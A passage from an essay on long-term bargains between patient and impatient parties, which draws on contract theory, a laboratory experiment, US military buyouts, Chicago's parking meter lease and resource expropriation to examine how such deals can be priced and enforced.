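Chatterjee and Garrett prove that a borrower that reports being impatient gets to consume earlier, but on worse terms. At the start, the borrower wants more goods in the futures where it turns out to be patient, because later periods will then count for more. But if reporting patience brought more goods without any drawback, every borrower would claim to be patient. The contract therefore limits how much extra a patient borrower gets. In a three-period version, it also delays the patient borrower's goods further than that borrower would choose, so that an impatient borrower won't claim to be patient.

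In one numerical example, the discount factor is either 1 or 0.5, and a borrower that turns out to be impatient in the second period gets consumption worth 13% less from then on. With many possible discount factors, small changes in patience can lead to small changes in terms. These distortions arise even if the borrower knows the true odds, and a regulator who also can't observe the borrower's patience couldn't make the borrower better off.

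The model also covers borrowers who overestimate how patient they will be. In one version, the borrower always turns out impatient but believes it might not. The lenders design the contract for the patient person the borrower hopes to become, so the borrower ends up consuming too late by its own standards. A buyer that overestimates its future patience could similarly agree to a handover that is too far in the future.

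For the forest, this suggests giving a party a menu of options in advance instead of a right to demand new terms. The buyer might be allowed to draw some income before year 40 if it gives up more of the income afterwards. Only an impatient buyer would take that option, so nobody would have to prove how patient they were. But the model assumes that nobody can leave and that patience is redrawn every period. It therefore describes fluctuating rates better than a lasting change, such as a seller's conversion to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Institutions shouldn't copy its exact terms into a bargain.

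### Promises that hold at many discount rates

The parties can also write terms that they will want to keep across a range of discount rates. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for strategies that remain optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. The idea goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell, who applied it to single decision-makers in 1962. Players who use such strategies don't need to know exactly how patient the others are. Their rates can differ and even change over time, as long as everyone stays patient enough. If a party is a group, its members can agree on the strategy without agreeing on a discount rate.

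Cavounidis and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for games in which players can see everything the others have done. Under a mild technical condition, sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than a certain floor.

The floor can be higher than usual because some punishments become impossible. The harshest punishment in a game may require the punisher to choose at random between two actions, which it will do only if both are equally good for it. If one action gives it less today, a later reward has to make up the difference. But a later reward can exactly offset an immediate loss at only one discount rate, not across a range, so the two actions must be equally good right away. In one example, the other players can therefore push a culprit's payoff down only to 3/4, rather than 1/2.

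The restriction is tighter when players have poorer information. If they share only a noisy public signal and have no public coin, they can almost never randomise, except where doing so would already be an equilibrium of a single round. If each player sees only private, independent signals, then in games like the prisoner's dilemma only strategies that never cooperate survive. Owners who expect drift therefore have even more reason to keep open accounts.

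Cavounidis and colleagues deliberately leave aside the gains that players with different discount rates can make by trading across time, so they don't prove that any version of this bargain would last. Their test is still useful. The plain two-phase deal fails it, because the more patient the seller becomes, the more it wants to leave.

A permanent minimum does much better. If it equals what the seller would get by leaving, the seller's discount rate no longer matters. The buyer still has to be patient enough to stay. With a 20% minimum and a handover between years 35 and 36, that requires a discount rate below 1.3% at signing and below about 3% in year 20.

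One weakness is that a seller that turns patient may become able to take more than 20%. An extra tenth of the forest for ever is worth £2 million to a seller that discounts at 5% and £10 million to one that discounts at 1%, so a seller that turns patient will spend up to five times as much on lawyers or guards to get it. The designer should set the minimum according to what a patient seller could seize, even if the seller is impatient today.

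### Locking in values

The parties could also try to prevent drift. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people with modest values might deliberately preserve them, because if they came to want more, they would have to compete for resources they don't care about today. A seller could choose trustees who share its impatience, or write its discount rate into a charter that nobody can amend. If this worked, the parties could make the original deal and keep its full gains.

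Locking in the seller's discount rate would also preserve any mistake in it. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* warns against locking in values too early and argues for a society that stays open to variation. A seller with a 10% doubt about its rate has an especially strong reason not to lock it in, since doing so would prevent its successors from finding out whether the doubt was justified. The buyer profits from the seller's impatience, so it shouldn't have any say over what those successors learn.

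A narrower commitment avoids most of this. The charter can bind the seller to honour one particular sale and leave its trustees free to form their own views about the future and act on them with whatever the seller still owns. Patient trustees might then regret the sale, but they could stop selling and start saving.

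## What happened when people made similar bargains

One laboratory experiment closely resembles the forest owners' bargain, and soldiers, a city and many mining countries have made real deals in which one side took money early and gave up later income. Nobody has observed a bargain like the forest owners' over centuries.

### Patient and impatient players in a laboratory

The experiment by Agranov and colleagues comes closest to a two-phase deal. At Princeton, 204 participants played a game in pairs. In each round, the two players could choose 6 points for the first player and 1 for the second, or the reverse. If their choices didn't match, both got nothing.

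The experimenters couldn't make anyone more patient, so they gave each player a fixed chance of staying in the game after every round. A player with a 30% chance should give next round's points 30% of the weight of this round's, as a very impatient person would. Each participant played ten games, with partners drawn at random each time. Partners could chat freely before a game but not during it. Participants received $7.50 for every 100 points.

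| Chances of staying in | Participants | Games in which players took turns | Games in which one player got the 6s first and the other got them ever after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% |

These figures cover the first twelve rounds of each participant's last five games. In the group with chances of 90% and 30%, nearly every pair that traded gave the 6s to the impatient player for two or three rounds and then to the patient player.

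Both players gain a lot from this. Taking turns, with the impatient player going first, would be worth an average of 6.9 points to the impatient player and 33.7 to the patient one. Giving the impatient player three early rounds raises those values to 8.4 and 46.5. Participants found the trade quickly. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Online Appendix for “Coordination with Differential Time Preferences”*, report that 75% of the first five games in this group already followed it.

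Even a small difference in patience helped players coordinate. When both had a 30% chance of staying in, each badly wanted the first 6, and about 14% of pairs got nothing in the first round. When one had a 40% chance and the other 30%, the less patient player usually went first, and that share fell to about 7%.

Fairness seems to have mattered little. In the group with the largest difference, the patient player could expect over five times as many points as the other player, yet fewer than 5% of participants mentioned fairness when they explained their choices. In the bargaining experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, about half of opening offers were equal splits. People may accept a very unequal division more easily when they take different rounds than when they split a sum of money.

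#### Why nobody broke the agreement

No pair in this group that had agreed on a trade broke it. This should reassure a buyer only a little, because the impatient player had almost no reason to cheat. After the switch, it still earned 1 point a round by cooperating, and it got nothing if it refused while its partner carried on. Cooperating after the switch was therefore still better for the impatient player than its fallback, a condition that the forest's two-phase deal fails.

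The impatient player also had very little left to gain. It had a 2.7% chance of still being in the game by round 4, and it didn't find out whether it was still in until the end of a block of twelve rounds. At the start of the game, all its points from round 4 onwards were worth about a third of a cent.

Some players did cheat when they had more at stake in the next round. In each of the two groups that paired impatient players with each other, seven players agreed to take turns and then broke the agreement within two rounds.

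Some games in the group with chances of 90% and 30% lasted longer. The patient player got the 6 every time in 87% of 38 pairs in the second block of twelve rounds, and in 69% of 13 pairs in the third. The impatient player was almost certainly out of the game by then, so boredom or mistakes probably explain the decline better than temptation.

A harder test would let either player press a button that gives both of them 3 points a round for the rest of the game, and would tell players in every round whether they were still in the game. An impatient player who had taken 6 points in each of the first three rounds should then press the button in round 4. The patient player would end up with about 25 points on average, compared with 30 from pressing the button at the start, so the patient player should refuse the trade. The forest buyer faces the same problem on a larger scale, and the experiment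 did not test how people would handle it.

The experiment is good evidence that people can see the gains from trading across time and agree on a plan when each side knows how patient the other is, but very weak evidence that a seller will honour a deal once it would rather leave. The "later" rounds also came a few minutes after the early ones, and the same two people played every round.

### Soldiers who took the lump sum

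In the early 1990s, the United States had to shrink its armed forces after the Cold War. It offered mid-career service members who left a choice between an annuity lasting twice as many years as they had served and a lump sum equal to six years of the annuity. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) studied the choices of more than 65,000 of them.

In this trade, the person leaving was the seller and the government was the buyer. The government paid money early and avoided payments that could have lasted thirty years or more. *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, a later review by Warner, Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), reprints some typical offers.

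| Person leaving | Lump sum | Annuity | Annuity's value at 7% a year | Share taking the lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlisted, 7 years' service | $16,655 | $2,776 for 14 years | $25,973 | 95% |
| Enlisted, 15 years' service | $51,216 | $8,536 for 30 years | $113,342 | 74% |
| Officer, 7 years' service | $34,709 | $5,785 for 14 years | $54,129 | 71% |
| Officer, 15 years' service | $94,114 | $15,686 for 30 years | $208,274 | 30% |

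Someone who cared only about the total value of the money would have had to discount future payments by at least 17.5% a year to prefer the lump sum. Over 90% of enlisted personnel and about half of officers took it anyway, which saved the government $1.7 billion.

Pleeter and Warner estimated that the average apparent discount rate was 10% or 19% for officers and 35% or 54% for enlisted personnel, depending on the statistical model. About 3 points of each rate reflect the annuity's lack of protection against inflation rather than impatience. About half of the gap between the two groups came from differences in the size of the payments, since people seem to discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

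But a second choice gave very different results. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year could stay in a less generous pension scheme and receive $30,000 at once, or move to a more generous one without the cash. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the service members' choices implied average apparent discount rates of 4.3% for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel, after inflation.

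The most likely explanation is that the people leaving in the 1990s needed cash. They had little warning, were changing careers, and faced unemployment above 8%. Those choosing in the 2000s still had their jobs. A third of the enlisted personnel in the later study were also putting money into a savings plan that had been earning only 3% to 5% a year after inflation, with no employer contribution. They probably wouldn't have done that if they discounted at 35%.

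What looks like impatience here was mostly need, and many of the sellers would probably have done better with a loan. The data show what people chose when they left, but not how many regretted it ten years later.

#### Using the seller's impatience to set the price

Congress later let people who retire from the military swap a quarter or half of the pension payments they would get before about age 67 for a lump sum. The law, the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2016 fiscal year, requires the Defense Department to calculate the sum from the average personal discount rates of military personnel. The department set the rate at 6.99% a year after inflation.

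A retiree who gives up $10,000 a year for 25 years, protected against inflation, gets a lump sum of about $117,000 when the payments are discounted at 6.99%. The government expects its pension fund to earn 2.5%, and at that rate the same payments would cost it about $184,000. The retiree therefore gets less than two thirds of what the government saves.

The American Academy of Actuaries objected that a lump sum calculated with a high personal discount rate is well below the pension's market value. Private employers have to use rates based on corporate bonds, and those rates were below 2% after inflation when Horowitz and colleagues wrote. Horowitz and colleagues answered the fairness objection by saying that nobody has to take the lump sum. As with a very low price in the forest, the seller's freedom to refuse is no reason to set the price near the lowest the seller would accept. A designer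 who measures a seller's discount rate should use it to check that the seller gains, and should set the price some other way.

#### A sale with nothing left to hand over

The 1990s deals had no enforcement problem because the government was buying out its own debt. Once it had paid the lump sum, it no longer owed an annuity, so the seller had nothing to withhold. The forest's seller, by contrast, has to give up goods it already holds.

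A designer can sometimes copy this. If the buyer already controls the forest and owes the seller a yearly payment, the seller can sell its later payments for cash, and it can't refuse to hand over the forest because the buyer already has it. The seller could still go to court or try to seize the forest, but both are harder than refusing to leave. For a claim a thousand years away, though, the buyer would have to hold the forest safely for all that time and keep making the earlier payments to the seller.

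### Chicago's parking meters

Chicago sold income much further into the future for $1.157 billion in December 2008, when it leased its 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years. The mayor's administration published the terms on 2 December and the city council approved them two days later by 40 votes to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City’s Parking Meters* (2009).

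#### Whether the price was too low

The inspector general's middle estimate of what the meters were worth to the city was about $2.13 billion, so the city had apparently lost $974 million. The city's financial adviser replied in William Blair's *Chicago Metered Parking System Transaction Summary and Valuation Analysis* (2009) that the price was fair. It accused the inspector general of overstating the meters' net income by $9 million a year, but the main disagreement was about how to value later money. The inspector general had reduced it by 7.06% a year and William Blair by 10% to 14%. (Both figures allow for risk and for what other investments earn, so neither is a rate of pure time preference.)

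That difference is enough to explain the dispute. An income that starts at $100 million a year and grows by 3% a year for 75 years is worth about $2.3 billion when discounted at 7.06% a year, and $1.1 billion at 12%.

A 2022 audit, quoted in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory on the City's Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024), found that the investors had recovered their whole investment and $502.5 million more, with 61 years left on the lease. In October 2026 they sold the lease to the firm Stonepeak. *Stonepeak Completed Its $2.53 Billion Acquisition of Chicago Parking Meters* (2026) puts meter revenue up to the sale at roughly $2.16 billion.

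Those totals make the deal look worse than it was, because they count a dollar in 2026 the same as a dollar in 2009. If all the revenue had been profit, the investors would have earned at most about 13% a year, including the sale. If a quarter of the revenue went on costs, they earned about 10%. That is a high rate for a city with an AA credit rating to pay to raise money, though the city also passed on to the investors the risk that people would stop parking.

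Much of the buyers' gain came from raising prices rather than from patience. The company was willing to annoy drivers with increases that the city was unwilling to make. Three quarters of the meters had charged 25 cents an hour for more than twenty years, and the lease allowed some prices to rise to $2 within five years. William Blair estimated that the meters would have been worth at most $276 million to the city if it had kept them and raised prices by only 3% a year.

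The strangest part of the deal is the lease's 75-year term. At 12% a year, income after year 40 makes up only about 3% of the total value in the example above. A forty-year lease would therefore have sold for almost as much, and the city would have got its meters back 35 years sooner. Investors who want 12% a year place too little value on distant income to count as patient buyers here. Before giving up a distant claim, a seller should ask for separate prices for the near and distant parts, and keep the distant part if nobody offers a fair price for it.

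#### Where the money went

William Blair lists what the city did with the nearly $3.6 billion it raised by leasing a toll road, some garages and the meters in three deals. More than $1 billion went into long-term reserves to replace the lost income, $925 million paid off debt, and over $700 million was for budget relief over the next few years.

Chicago's long-term reserve was much like the savings fund that would protect the forest seller's successors, but the city controlled it and was facing a recession. Chicago newspapers reported that the city spent most of the meter money within about three years, largely to close budget gaps. This is the best practical reason to have someone other than the seller hold such a fund.

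#### Regret

In September 2026 Pat Dowell, chair of the Chicago City Council's finance committee, called the city's parking meter lease "a textbook case of what not to do in municipal finance", according to CBS News' *City Council Finance Committee backs $2.53 billion sale of Chicago parking meters*.

This doesn't prove that sellers come to regret giving up the far future, because the inspector general made the main complaints about price and haste within six months, when hardly any of the later income had fallen due. A better price and a longer debate would have answered much of that criticism. Officials who never received the $1.157 billion have an additional reason to object, since they now have to manage without the income.

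#### Why the lease held

The city has kept to the lease for almost eighteen years. By the end of 2025, it had paid nearly $174 million for meters it took out of service, for instance during street events. It also agreed to a $15.5 million settlement of a dispute that began during the pandemic. Scott Waguespack, an alderman who voted against the lease in 2008, thought the council had no choice but to settle. *Unwilling to make 'a bad deal even worse,' Mayor Johnson drops out* quotes him calling the agreement "ironclad."

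It probably helped that the company can sue the city in courts the city doesn't control, and that the company runs the meters itself, so drivers pay it directly. To break the deal, the city would have to seize the meters, which is much more conspicuous than missing a payment.

The city also looked into buying the lease back. WBBM Newsradio reported that it bid $2.8 billion, then raised its offer to $3.2 billion, but withdrew when it realised that money from meters and parking tickets wouldn't repay the loan. According to CBS News' *Chicago City Council to hold meeting on how to use $75 million*, the city would also have had to raise parking rates every year. (It is unclear why Stonepeak's winning bid of $2.53 billion was so much lower.) Like the forest seller that turns patient in year 20, the city had spent the early money and couldn't afford to buy back the later income.

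The city did have one useful right, to approve any transfer of the lease. In return for approving the sale to Stonepeak, it got $75 million immediately, 5% of the meters' net income for the remaining 57 years, and 2% of the price of any future sale. City officials expect the 5% share to bring in $367 million. Bill Conway, an alderman and former investment banker, expects about $140 million once the company has deducted interest and depreciation. Buyers will pay less at the start if the seller keeps a right of approval, because their position is harder to sell, but the right gives the seller's successors a chance to improve the terms without breaking the deal.

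The mayor wanted to put the $75 million towards the pension payment already due in 2027, which would have helped close that year's budget gap. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council votes to use $75 million parking meter payment* reports that the council instead voted 44 to 6 to make an extra payment towards pension debt, which supporters expect to save $213 million over time. The council had once sold 75 years of income for quick relief, but it chose the patient option when it next had a lump sum. Its apparent discount rate depends a great deal on who is in office and how short of money they are.

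Chicago's lease has lasted eighteen years, which is too short a record to show that any contract is safe enough for a much longer bargain. Even with a 4% chance of collapsing each year, the lease would have had about an even chance of lasting this long. The forest's buyer can accept a yearly risk of only 0.7% for a handover in year 40, and a bargain needs a yearly risk below 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

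### Mines, oil fields and the obsolescing bargain

Courts can force Chicago to obey them, but often no court can force a national government that leases a mine or an oil field to a foreign company. In the early 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described what tends to happen after such a deal and called it the "obsolescing bargain".

Before a mine exists, the company can invest elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. The company then spends years and a great deal of money on shafts, roads and machinery that it can't move. Once the mine is working, the government has the investment it wanted and sees little reason to keep its promise of low taxes. It can demand a larger share or take over the mine, and the company will usually accept worse terms rather than abandon what it has built.

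The government is then in the forest seller's position, with only its obligations left to meet. This can happen even if the government isn't impatient and the company isn't patient. Many governments lack the capital to dig a mine, and mining companies often want their money back within a few years. Receiving its benefits first is enough to tempt the government to break the bargain, and a difference in discount rates makes the temptation stronger.

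Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, counted more than 500 forced takeovers of foreign businesses in developing countries between 1960 and 1979. They peaked in the mid-1970s and then became much rarer. Kobrin attributed the decline largely to governments getting better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, which let them get much of what they wanted without taking ownership. The decline therefore doesn't mean that governments began to keep their promises. A buyer that protects itself only against seizure may still lose most of its income to a new tax.

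Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied government takeovers of foreign oil companies between 1960 and 2006 and found that they were more likely when oil prices were high and when governments faced few checks on their power. High prices make an oil field more valuable to seize. They also make governments regret the original terms, which look worse the more the company earns.

The forest seller's permanent minimum can allow for this if it is a share of the income instead of a fixed sum. Suppose the seller could seize a fifth of the forest's income at any time. A fixed minimum of £200,000 a year removes the temptation while the forest earns £1 million, but not if timber prices triple, because the seller could then seize £600,000. A minimum of 20% rises with the income, so it fails only if the seller becomes able to seize a larger share, as a government may once it has learned to run the mine for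 itself.

Over thousands of years, the parties to a bargain will probably look more like these governments than like Chicago. A city can rely on its state and country to outlast a 75-year lease. A party that holds a planet, or even a country, may have no higher authority over it when the handover is due, and by then it will have had centuries to learn to manage without the buyer.
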